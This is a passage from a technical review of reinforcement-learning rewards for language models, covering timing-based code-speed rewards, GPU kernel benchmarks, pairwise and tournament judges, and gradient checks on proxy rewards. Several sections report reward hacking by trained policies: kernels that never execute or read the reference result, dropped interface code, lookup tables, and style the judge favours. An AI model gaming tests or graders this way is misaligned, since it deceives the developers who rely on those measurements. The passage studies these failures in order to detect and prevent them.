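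Chambon and colleagues also tried rewards that rise continuously with speed for correct programs. With these rewards, at most 24.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs were both correct and in the fastest half, against 29.8% with the corresponding binary reward. They believe that coarser rewards keep some of the timing noise out of the gradient. This is plausible for programs far from the threshold, where small timing errors don't change the binary reward, but such errors can still change it for programs near the threshold.

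A program should have to be correct before it earns any reward for speed. When a reward added separate scores for correctness and speed, fast but wrong programs could still earn something, and the share of correct programs fell from 46.2% to 35.8%. When speed was the only objective, none of the programs were correct. More accurate timing would not have prevented this, because a program that skips the work really is faster. The additive reward did less damage to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, whose share of correct programs fell from 70.2% to 68.3%.

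Each training run took between 8 and 32 GPU machines for a day or more, so Chambon and colleagues first screened possible rewards with an offline simulator. The simulator replaces the policy's outputs with human solutions of known speed, uses stored timings, and checks whether faster solutions receive higher rewards. In the later training runs, the share of programs in the fastest 30% had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how consistently the simulated reward rose with solution quality, and no correlation with how noisy that reward was. However, the screening had already removed the noisiest designs, and the smaller variation in noise makes a correlation harder to detect.

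### Changes to GRPO

A reward that requires both correctness and speed is hard to earn. Early in training, the rollouts in 40% to 50% of groups could all receive equal rewards, and such groups give no gradient. Chambon and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per prompt, using 16 in their main runs, to make these groups less common and to estimate the mean reward more precisely.

Larger training batches had the clearest benefit. In relative terms, they raised correctness by 10% to 25% and the share of programs in the fastest 30% by up to 60%. These gains are consistent with timing noise averaging out across more rollouts.

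They also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which reduces the influence of any group where a timing fluctuation lifts a single program over the threshold.

GRPO normally divides each rollout's loss by its length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long failed answer. Chambon and colleagues divided by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead. They also weighted each reward by its rollout's length when computing the baseline, so that positive and negative advantages cancel over all the tokens in a group. Because this baseline depends on the rollout's own length and reward, it can slightly change the expected direction of the gradient when lengths differ.

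Chambon and colleagues' last change was to remove stale timings. In their system, some machines generate and time rollouts while others update the policy, so a batch can contain timings from different states of the service. A slow program timed under light load may then look better than a fast one timed under heavy load. The researchers discarded rollouts more than 30 training steps old, which raised scores by about 5%, and also avoided storing old rollouts for reuse.

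### Speed gained and correctness lost

The table gives the percentage of generated programs that were correct, and the percentage that were also among the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions. "All tests" means the original tests plus the new correctness and speed tests. Under the duration rewards, a correct program scored higher if its average running time was shorter.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% | Fastest 10% |
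|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness, all tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Duration, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Duration, speed tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ranking, fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Correctness, original tests | 54.8 | 21.1 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
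| Qwen2.5 32B | Correctness, all tests | 60.0 | 28.7 | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ranking, fastest 30% | 55.7 | 39.6 | 24.2 | 8.5 |
| CWM 32B | Correctness, original tests | 69.8 | 30.7 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| CWM 32B | Correctness, all tests | 71.5 | 35.6 | 17.1 | 4.7 |
| CWM 32B | Ranking, fastest 30% | 70.2 | 50.4 | 30.9 | 9.8 |

On the original tests, rewarding short durations produced almost no improvement. With the speed tests, it raised the share in the fastest half by 1.1 points compared with training for correctness on all tests, but lowered correctness by 3.8 points. The ranking reward raised that share by 11 to 15 points in all three models. Repeated runs of the same setting differed by far less, so chance does not explain these gains.

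Chambon and colleagues say that correctness was preserved, which is true relative to training on the original tests. Training for correctness on all the tests is a fairer baseline, because it separates the effect of the reward from that of better tests. Against that baseline, correctness was 0.7 points lower for the smallest model, 1.3 for CWM and 4.3 for Qwen2.5 32B. The first two differences are within the variation between runs, but the third is probably a real loss.

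Training with the ranking reward lowered correctness on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, by 2.5 to 3.6 points compared with training on the original tests. Training only for correctness on all the tests also lowered it, by 0.8 to 2.1 points, so the ranking reward accounts for only part of the fall. The speed gains carried over to LiveCodeBench. For each problem, Chambon and colleagues compared the median passing program from CWM trained with the ranking reward with the one from CWM trained only for correctness. Excluding ties, the ranking reward produced the faster program on 83% of problems. They scored correctness on LiveCodeBench without time limits, so faster programs could not make up for lost correctness.

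### What made the programs faster

A timer rewards any change that saves time, whether or not it improves the algorithm. Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest correct programs from two versions of CWM, one trained for speed and one only for correctness, and had another language model classify the differences. In 47% of the classified pairs, the speed-trained version's program was faster because of faster input and output, and in 34% because of small savings such as tighter loops. A better algorithm, data structure or mathematical shortcut accounted for about 15%. The judging model identified the faster program in only 68% of its attempts and left 22% of pairs unclassified, so these figures may miss subtler improvements.

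The models trained for speed also tended to omit class wrappers and other interface code, which takes time to run but which other software may need to call the program. Programs without this code still passed the training tests, so omitting it could only raise the reward. The grader therefore rewarded an unintended behaviour, and reducing timing noise makes the policy learn that behaviour more reliably.

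### Timing programs for graphics processors

Kernels are short programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Companies want fast ones because AI models spend most of their computing time in them. The KernelBench benchmark asks a model to replace operations in the PyTorch library with faster kernels. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's maintainers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes several timing faults.

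Dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could make up most of the measurement. If launching takes 10 microseconds and two kernels compute for 5 and 10, the timer returns 15 and 20, and a twofold difference in compute time is measured as 1.33-fold. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove this error because the launch time is added to every run. The maintainers resized the tasks to take between 1 and 15 ms on an H100 GPU. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 ms.

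Other faults let a model earn a high reward without writing a fast kernel. A GPU works independently of the processor that controls it, so a timer can stop before the GPU has finished or can measure the wrong queue of work. Some generated programs did no computation and passed because the grader read the reference program's result, which was still in memory. Others contained a kernel but never called it. A policy can learn these exploits because they work on every run, unlike random jitter, which it cannot learn to control.

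The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 performs at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision. The multiplication therefore takes at least 0.138 ms, and any shorter measured time indicates a fault. This check is easy to run but catches only impossible results, so a program that skipped the work and appeared to take 0.2 ms would pass.

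Weak tasks can cause the same problem even with an accurate clock. The research organisation METR excluded 43 KernelBench tasks for reasons such as nearly constant outputs. In one type of task, the correct answer was always 1, so a program could skip the calculation and still be correct. The maintainers repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced those they could not repair.

### Rewarding useful speedups

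*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that addresses several of these faults. Each GPU runs one job at a time, in a fresh process, and the timer averages repeated runs after a warm-up. The environment records which generated kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none do. Without this check, training stopped producing improvements after about 50 steps. With it, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's programs that exploited the grader fell from about 20% to 3% on one part of KernelBench. Both figures come from the same check, so they omit any exploits it can't detect.

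The basic reward for a correct program is 1 plus its speedup over the PyTorch reference, capped at 3 so that a timing fault can't produce an enormous reward. A program that merely matches the reference's speed earns 2. Policies learned to replace a trivial operation with a kernel and leave the slow parts to PyTorch. In one such program, the generated kernel accounted for 0.014% of GPU time.

Liu and colleagues therefore added a bonus equal to the share of GPU time spent in generated kernels. They also discarded rollouts with a share below 30%, and kept those between 30% and 40% with a probability that rose with the share. Together these changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. An earlier change that only stabilised training had not done so.

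The bonus can also favour slower programs. Let $T_0$ be the reference's running time, $a$ the time spent in PyTorch operations and $g$ the time spent in generated kernels. Below the cap, and ignoring other overheads, the reward for a correct program is

$$R = 1 + \frac{T_0}{a+g} + \frac{g}{a+g}.$$

Suppose that $T_0$ is 10 ms and a program spends 6 ms in PyTorch and 4 ms in its own kernels, for a reward of 2.4. Replacing the PyTorch part with a kernel that takes 9 ms raises the total time to 13 ms and the reward to 2.77. Liu and colleagues argue that limiting the bonus to 1 keeps the speedup dominant, but the limit isn't sufficient here, since the slower program earns the higher reward. Their results suggest that such cases did not dominate training.

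They also changed how they computed advantages. Their policy revises each program over up to three turns, and the return for a turn is the sum of its reward and all later ones. As in ordinary GRPO, subtracting the group mean shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $1 - 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of valid rollouts at that turn. The factor is 0.94 for 16 rollouts and 0.75 for 4. Some rollouts end early, so later turns can have smaller groups and therefore less weight, which can change the direction of the combined gradient. The leave-one-out baseline removes the factor.

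This baseline gave better results in training than the group mean. Liu and colleagues suggest that it gives rare successes a larger learning signal, but it multiplies every advantage in a group, including those of failures, by the same factor of $N/(N-1)$. For a full group of 16, the increase is only 7%, so it is unlikely to explain a large improvement by itself.

Measured speedups also depend on the reference code. PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, but it includes a compiler that can combine them. On the benchmark's second level, 25.6% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, but only 1.9% met the same standard against compiled code. Most of the kernels that beat ordinary PyTorch by this margin therefore offered little advantage to a developer who already uses the compiler.

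## Tournaments and pairwise judges as graders

Unlike time, the quality of a travel plan or a research report has no unit of measurement, and language models that score such outputs one at a time often fail to separate them. When *QUEST* (2026) had a judge score reports against a list of criteria, about half of the scores were close to the maximum. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found in one example that rescoring the same output changed its score about as much as scores differed within the group. Both projects turned to comparisons, in which a judge decides which of two outputs for the same prompt is better.

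### From match results to advantages

The simplest reward is an output's win rate, the share of its matches that it wins. Its opponents can come from a fixed pool or from the other rollouts in the group. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that a judge can return a probability of preference instead of a winner, and the trainer can average these probabilities to get the reward.

A second method fits a rating $s_i$ to each output with the Bradley–Terry model, in which output $i$ beats output $j$ with probability

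$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same formula on a different scale, where one unit of $s$ is about 174 points. An output that wins every match would have an infinite rating, so *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) adds a term that pulls ratings towards a neutral value. The paper also allows for ties by multiplying $e^{s_j}$ in the denominator by a number $\nu$ above 1. With $\nu = 1.5$, two equally good outputs tie 20% of the time.

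The third method keeps only the order of the outputs. In ArenaRL, the best of $N$ outputs has rank 0, the worst has rank $N-1$, and each output's reward is $1 - \text{rank}/(N-1)$.

In the following example, each pair in a group of four outputs plays four matches. A and B draw 2–2, A beats C 3–1, A beats D 4–0, B and C draw 2–2, B beats D 4–0, and C beats D 3–1. The last three columns use GRPO's advantage formula.

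| Output | Wins out of 12 | Win rate | Rating | Rank reward | Advantage from win rate | Advantage from rating | Advantage from rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.34 |
| B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| C | 6 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 0.08 | −1.85 | 0.00 | −1.62 | −1.65 | −1.34 |

Win rates and ratings give similar advantages. Ranks give A three times the advantage of B for one extra win, and they give C a negative advantage although it won half of its matches. Without ties, the rank advantages of four outputs are always these four numbers, even if the outputs are equally good and chance decided the order. A ranked group without ties therefore always produces an update, but that update may be pure noise. The same is true of any reward in a group of two, because GRPO turns every difference in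 score, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) used groups of this size.

Using only the ranks of reward scores can still help, even though it discards the gaps between them. *GOPO* (2026) replaced a reward model's scores with their ranks when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average reward-model score stayed higher than with ordinary GRPO throughout training, and benchmark scores rose sooner.

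### How many matches a win rate needs

If an output wins each match independently with probability $w$, the standard error of its win rate after $n$ matches is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

A win rate of 50% measured over 16 matches has a standard error of 0.125. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 400 matches. Detecting the same gap between two outputs takes about 800 matches per output, because both measurements are noisy. In a group of eight where every pair meets in both orders, each output plays only 14 matches, so one group is weak evidence of which of two similar outputs is better. Like other random errors, this noise averages out over many groups.

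The formula assumes that matches are independent. A nearly deterministic judge usually returns the same verdict when asked about the same pair again, so a repeat match adds little information, and a match against a new opponent adds more.

The number of matches needed to separate two outputs also depends on the strength of their opponent. Suppose the outputs' Bradley–Terry ratings differ by 0.5. Against an opponent rated halfway between them, they win 44% and 56% of matches, and separating them at two standard errors takes about 130 matches each. Against an opponent rated 4 above the weaker one, they win 1.8% and 2.9%, and the same test takes about 1,400 matches each. *QUEST* ran into this problem when it compared a policy's early reports with those of a stronger teacher model. The judge ruled nearly every match a loss for the policy, and the rewards were unusable for training.

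### Rewards that depend on the opponents

With a win-rate reward, the expected reward depends on two policies, the one in training and the one that supplies the opponents:

$$V(\theta, \phi) = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \pi_\phi(y' \mid x)\, P(y \text{ beats } y').$$

In self-play the policy supplies its own opponents, so $\phi = \theta$ and $V$ is exactly one half, however good the policy is. The policy still learns, because the trainer treats the opponents as fixed and follows the gradient with respect to $\theta$ alone. But the average reward cannot rise, so it cannot show progress or over-optimisation. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used training rewards only to check that grading was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

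Rewards within a group are also coupled, because one output's win is another's loss. If every pair in a group of $N$ plays once, the policy-gradient estimate with the group mean as baseline is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2N(N-1)} \sum_{\text{matches}} \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{winner}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{loser}} \mid x)\big).$$

A wrong verdict shifts the win rates of both outputs in the wrong direction. Because one output's win is another's loss, the mean win rate is always one half. Subtracting this constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, whereas subtracting the group mean from ordinary rewards scales it by $(G-1)/G$.

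Comparisons within a group cannot penalise a change that all its members share. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues penalised answers longer than their group's average, which removed the judge's preference for longer answers within groups. Average answer length still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. They attribute the growth partly to the writing style that the judge rewarded. The penalty could not stop this growth because the group's average, against which length was measured, rose too.

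### Cyclic preferences

A judge's preferences may also form a cycle. Suppose a judge prefers thorough answers to friendly ones, friendly answers to brief ones, and brief answers to thorough ones, each with probability 0.8. If all three kinds are equally common among the opponents, each kind wins half of its matches. A Bradley–Terry model then gives all three the same rating and predicts even matches, although the judge has a clear favourite between any two different kinds.

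Which answers the reward favours now depends entirely on the pool of opponents. Suppose a softmax policy produces thorough, friendly and brief answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against friendly opponents, the gradient raises the parameter for thorough answers and lowers the other two. Against brief opponents, it lowers the parameter for thorough answers and mainly raises the one for friendly answers. The cosine between the two gradients is −0.76, and neither direction is correct in general. In self-play the pool changes with the policy, so the favoured answer can keep changing.

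According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier studies found substantial cyclic preferences even in GPT-4, and six prompt templates reduced them only slightly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined these cycles in AlpacaEval, which ranks language models by their win rates against one fixed baseline model. It argues that comparisons with one opponent cannot reliably measure a model's strength when preferences are cyclic, and recommends tournaments, which average over the cycles but do not remove them.

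*S-SPPO* (2026) does not assume that outputs can be ranked on a single scale. It trains on each output's average win rate against the other sampled outputs. The comparison model judges pairs directly, so it can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A cycle can also arise by chance. If three outputs are equally good and the judge picks each winner at random, the three pairwise results form a cycle one time in four. Only repeated judgements can distinguish cyclic preferences from noise.

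### Random variation in language-model judges

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that question. The trials randomised the order of the answers, so this figure reflects both answer order and chance. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from text generation, lowered the figure from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

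If the majority verdict is right, a disagreement rate of 13.6% means the better output wins 86.4% of the time, and $J$ is 0.73. By the $1/J^2$ rule, the trainer needs about 1.9 times as many rollouts. The verdicts hardly varied on about half of the questions, but 23.6% disagreed with the majority on the rest.

This unevenness limits how much repeated judging helps. If every question had the average rate, a majority of three verdicts would match the long-run majority 95% of the time. Yagubyan found that three verdicts matched the 50-trial majority only about 90% of the time, and that reaching 95% took 11 verdicts. On the variable questions, even 50 verdicts were not enough to reach 95%. Outputs from one policy are often similar, so training may contain many such close pairs.

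Repeating a judgement doesn't remove the judge's stable preferences either. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. A trainer normally uses one judge and one prompt throughout, so these differences act as persistent errors. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam saved the judge's score for each slide so that identical slides would always score the same, but this also makes any random error in the saved score permanent.

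### Position, length and style

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges at temperature zero, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The bias, defined as the distance between 50% and the share of matches won by the answer shown first, ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.4. Qwen 3 8B also had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating its judgements would have reproduced the bias.

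Swapping the order of the two answers changed the median judge's verdict on about 9% of items in MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and on 17% in JudgeBench, which is harder. In *RARE* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 compared video scripts in both orders, and more than 80% of their preferences stayed the same.

Judging both orders and averaging the results stops position from favouring either output, but it weakens the signal. Suppose the log-odds that the first output wins equal its quality lead plus a position bonus. With a lead of 0.5 and no bonus, the better output wins 62% of matches. With a bonus of 2, it wins 92% when shown first and 18% when shown second, an average of 55%, so the trainer needs more matches to detect the better output. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, and *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity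 Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) drops tied outputs from the update. *J1* (2025) points out that a judge that scores outputs one at a time is consistent by construction, since there is no order to swap, but its scores can still be wrong.

Order-swapping cannot correct a preference for length or style, because an answer's length and style are the same in either position. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. In the training runs of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, however, an answer one standard deviation longer than others in its group gained 0.30 standard deviations of advantage before the length penalty. The two studies used different judges, prompts and texts, and longer arguments may sometimes be better. Still, a judge's length preference on a benchmark may differ from its preference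 on the outputs of a policy in training.

### Training with comparisons and with scores

ArenaRL reports the largest gains over pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each output separately. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips using online tools, then compared its plans with those of a strong commercial model. The trained model won 16.4% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO with pointwise scores did not change this win rate, while training on tournament ranks raised it to 41.8%. On writing tasks, which used no tools, the average benchmark score was 80.3 with ranks and 73.6 with pointwise scores.

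In the trip-planning comparison, the tournament judge read the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, but the pointwise judge read only the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than from comparing outputs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained with five tournament formats, using groups of eight.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Average win rate after training |
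|---|---|---|
| Each output against one reference output | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, pairing outputs with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded format first compares every output with one that the policy generated without random sampling, then uses the results to arrange the bracket so that strong outputs don't meet in the early rounds. It performed nearly as well as comparing every pair, with half the compute. But the test set had only 250 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the ranking of the formats is uncertain.

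Yang and colleagues gave the judge the same information under every reward design. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight rollouts per prompt and a 72-billion-parameter judge. In their tournaments, they shuffled the outputs, gave a point for each win, and repeated the knockout several times. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.1.

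| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One pointwise score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Pointwise scores by criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, best of ten settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, worst of ten settings | 41.2 | 46.0 |

Comparisons helped early in training, but after two passes GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion's scores separately, had caught up with the all-pairs win rate. The paper's headline gain of 4.5 points compares the best of ten tournament settings with the all-pairs result. On average, the settings beat the two strongest alternatives by little more than a point. More repeats should reduce match noise, yet two-player knockouts repeated one, two, three, four and eight times scored 50.2, 53.0, 47.8, 55.0 and 53.8. Each setting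 had only one run, so this irregular pattern suggests that chance accounts for several points. The same judge supplied the rewards and scored the benchmark, which could favour any policy that had learned that judge's preferences.

Comparisons were expensive. Training took 11 hours with pointwise scores, 68 with three knockouts per group and 89 with all pairs.

Final scores are only indirect evidence about the gradient. As with the experiments on corrupted graders, there are no published comparisons with a reference gradient, so it is unclear whether tournaments estimate the same gradient direction more accurately than pointwise scores do or reward a different direction.

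De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues looked more closely at what a judge rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The same model, updated at every step, judged all 28 pairs of its eight answers in both orders. The judge favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature they measured, and the policy used them more as training went on. On ambiguous dilemmas from another benchmark, the share of decisions that changed when the options were reordered fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the model accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. Each configuration had one run, and there was no pointwise version for comparison.

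Training also changed the judge, because the judge shared the policy's parameters. On a separate set of human-written arguments, the share of pairs it left undecided, through ties or verdicts that changed with the order, rose from 33.5% before training to 47.3% afterwards. Where both versions reached a decision, each agreed with human ratings about 82% of the time. With more pairs undecided, each round of judging gave the policy less to learn from.

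## Using gradients to inspect a reward

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found out what their judge rewarded by measuring stylistic features of the answers it preferred, such as how often the word "must" appeared. This method finds only the features that someone thought to measure. A policy gradient reflects every change the reward would make to the policy, so developers can use it to inspect the reward as well as to train the policy. They can check which way the reward pushes the policy, whether a trusted reward would push it the same way, and which rollouts push it in a different direction.

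In the sorting example, the exact gradient of true reward was (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) for the failing program, the correct function and the lookup table. Each rollout contributes its advantage times its score to the proxy gradient. If this contribution has a positive inner product with the true gradient, a small step along it raises the true reward.

| Rollout | Probability | Proxy advantage | Contribution to the proxy gradient | Inner product with the true gradient |
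|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fails the tests | 0.5 | −0.5 | (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10) | +0.063 |
| B, correct function | 0.3 | +0.5 | (−0.25, 0.35, −0.10) | +0.117 |
| C, lookup table | 0.2 | +0.5 | (−0.25, −0.15, 0.40) | −0.018 |

The probability-weighted average of the inner products is +0.063, so training on the proxy raises the true reward at first. Only the lookup-table rollouts lower it. Nobody knows the true gradient for a real model, so inspection needs a substitute, such as an expert's scores, a set of trusted problems, known solutions or a few labelled examples.

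### Comparing advantages with an expert's

The comparison that takes the least compute uses only rewards, not gradients. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models on two tasks that no program can check. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and also served as the proxy grader, while Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert with limited time. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert.

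Suppose that a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, so that $\Delta\pi = \eta\,\pi A_{\text{proxy}}$. The expected expert reward then changes by

$$\Delta V_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{proxy}} R_{\text{expert}}] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{proxy}} A_{\text{expert}}],$$

where the second step holds because proxy advantages average zero for each prompt. Ye and Benton divide this product by the standard deviations of the two advantages and average over prompts, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. In the sorting example the correlation is 0.65, while the exact gradients have a cosine of 0.77.

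The two numbers differ because the correlation treats outputs as unrelated. With $N$ rollouts, the inner product of the two estimated gradients is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A^{\text{proxy}}_i A^{\text{expert}}_j\; s_i \cdot s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of rollout $i$. The correlation keeps only the terms with $i = j$ and ignores differences in the scores' lengths. The remaining terms describe how training on one output changes the probability of another. They can matter a great deal, as the pass-rate probe of Li and colleagues showed for failed programs and reference solutions.

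Random grading errors lower the correlation. Suppose the average scores of the two graders correlate at 0.6, the expert makes no random errors, and half the variance of a single proxy grading is random. The measured correlation is then $0.6\sqrt{0.5} = 0.42$. Averaging six proxy gradings per output raises it to 0.56. Ye and Benton averaged six gradings for the stories and three for the research plans, which increased the correlation. Their expert's gradings also varied, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100 when it graded one story repeatedly.

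A clean measurement took on the order of 1,000 expert gradings. For the stories, Ye and Benton used 800 to compare 20 versions of the proxy's grading instructions, then trained on the best three together. The correlations varied by about ±0.1 across versions. When the instructions were rubrics (lists of criteria), a higher initial correlation usually led to a larger gain in expert reward. Instructions built from worked examples also reached high correlations, but policies over-optimised against them sooner.

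The correlation fell as training went on. In later rounds, expert reward sometimes declined while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton therefore use the correlation mainly to choose between graders built the same way. They ran each method only once or twice.

### Agreement without improvement

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared gradients directly and found a similar gap. They studied dense rewards, which give separate credit to each part of an answer. In their main version, they cut every answer to a mathematics problem at five points and sampled continuations from each cut. Each segment's reward was the change in the share of continuations that ended correctly.

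To isolate what the dense reward added, the comparison excluded the part of the resulting update that reweighting whole answers could have produced. The remainder had a mean cosine of 0.84 with a separate estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. Two control rewards, one of which shuffled the credits within each answer, had cosines of −0.01, so the method does not give a high cosine for every reward.

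Nevertheless, adding the dense reward with a low weight left accuracy within 3 points of ordinary GRPO, and adding it with a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. In the high-weight runs, the cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's outputs became much more random, and its KL distance from the starting policy was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy over-optimised the reward. The near-perfect cosine offers limited reassurance because the dense reward and the reference both estimate chances of success by sampling continuations, and because the cosine describes only a very small step, while training takes many larger ones.

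A cosine computed from averages also leaves out the noise in a single update. Singh and colleagues therefore measured an update's efficiency. If $u$ is the update and $L$ bounds the curvature of the objective, a step of size $a$ raises expected reward by at least $a\,u\cdot\nabla V - \tfrac{1}{2}La^2\lVert u\rVert^2$. Choosing the best $a$ on average gives a gain of

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[u \cdot \nabla V]\big)^2}{2L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

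For an unbiased estimate, this equals $\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2/2L$ times $\mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$, which is roughly the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient.

By this measure, the dense reward was 1.56 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token, because continuations made up 91% of the tokens. In training, the dense reward likewise led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates and trailed by 14.3 points after equal numbers of tokens. But when Singh and colleagues used efficiency to predict final accuracy, they overestimated it for all five rewards they checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average, which matters when the possible gains are only a point or two.

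### Ranking training problems by direction

Comparing the gradient for each training problem with a trusted direction can show which problems push the policy in a different direction. *GradAlign* gets its trusted direction by sampling rollouts for every problem in a small validation set and averaging their GRPO gradients. It then estimates a gradient for each candidate training problem, ranks the candidates by their cosine similarity to the validation gradient, and trains on the highest-ranked ones. It repeats this process every ten steps with the current policy.

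One test corrupted half of the candidate problems by using a coin flip to set each rollout's reward, whatever the answer. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, the validation set came from one mathematics competition, and the test problems came from others. Each rule selected a quarter of the candidates.

| Selection rule | Corrupted share at the start | Corrupted share at step 100 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
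| Highest cosine with the validation gradient | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| Gradient similarity among training problems | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

Going by the first row, the method initially selected 41% of the sound problems and 9% of the corrupted ones. By step 100 these shares were 35% and 15%. The separation may have weakened because the policy had learned to solve many of the sound problems, which then gave mostly unanimous groups and little signal. Coin-flip rewards keep producing mixed groups however good the policy is. This also explains why the last rule fails, since it treats problems with random rewards as ideally difficult.

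The method also picked out relevant problems from a mixed collection. Countdown arithmetic puzzles made up 12% of the candidates and all of the validation set. Initially, 92.9% of the selected problems were Countdown puzzles. After 50 steps, the policy solved 34.0% of test puzzles, compared with 10.4% under random selection. With only 10 puzzles in the validation set, the policy solved 32.7%.

These results don't require precise gradients for individual problems. A ranking of thousands of problems can be useful even if the estimates are as noisy as those in the earlier repeat measurements, as long as the errors are largely independent.

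The coin flips are random errors with $J = 0$, so their expected gradient is zero and they can't pull the policy consistently towards a flaw. A language model judged the answers to both the training and validation problems. If that judge had consistently passed answers with a certain phrase, the validation gradient could have pointed towards the phrase too.

*GradAlign* also warns about using GRPO's standardised advantages to inspect a timer or partial credit. Standardising preserves the expected direction of the gradient for each prompt when rewards are 0 or 1, but may change it for other rewards. Suppose three equally likely outputs have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and are sampled in groups of two. The exact gradient is proportional to (−4, −1, 5). Standardising leaves only the sign of each difference in reward, so the expected update is proportional to (−2, 0, 2). The two directions are still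 close in this example, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the change in direction.

### Gradients from known solutions

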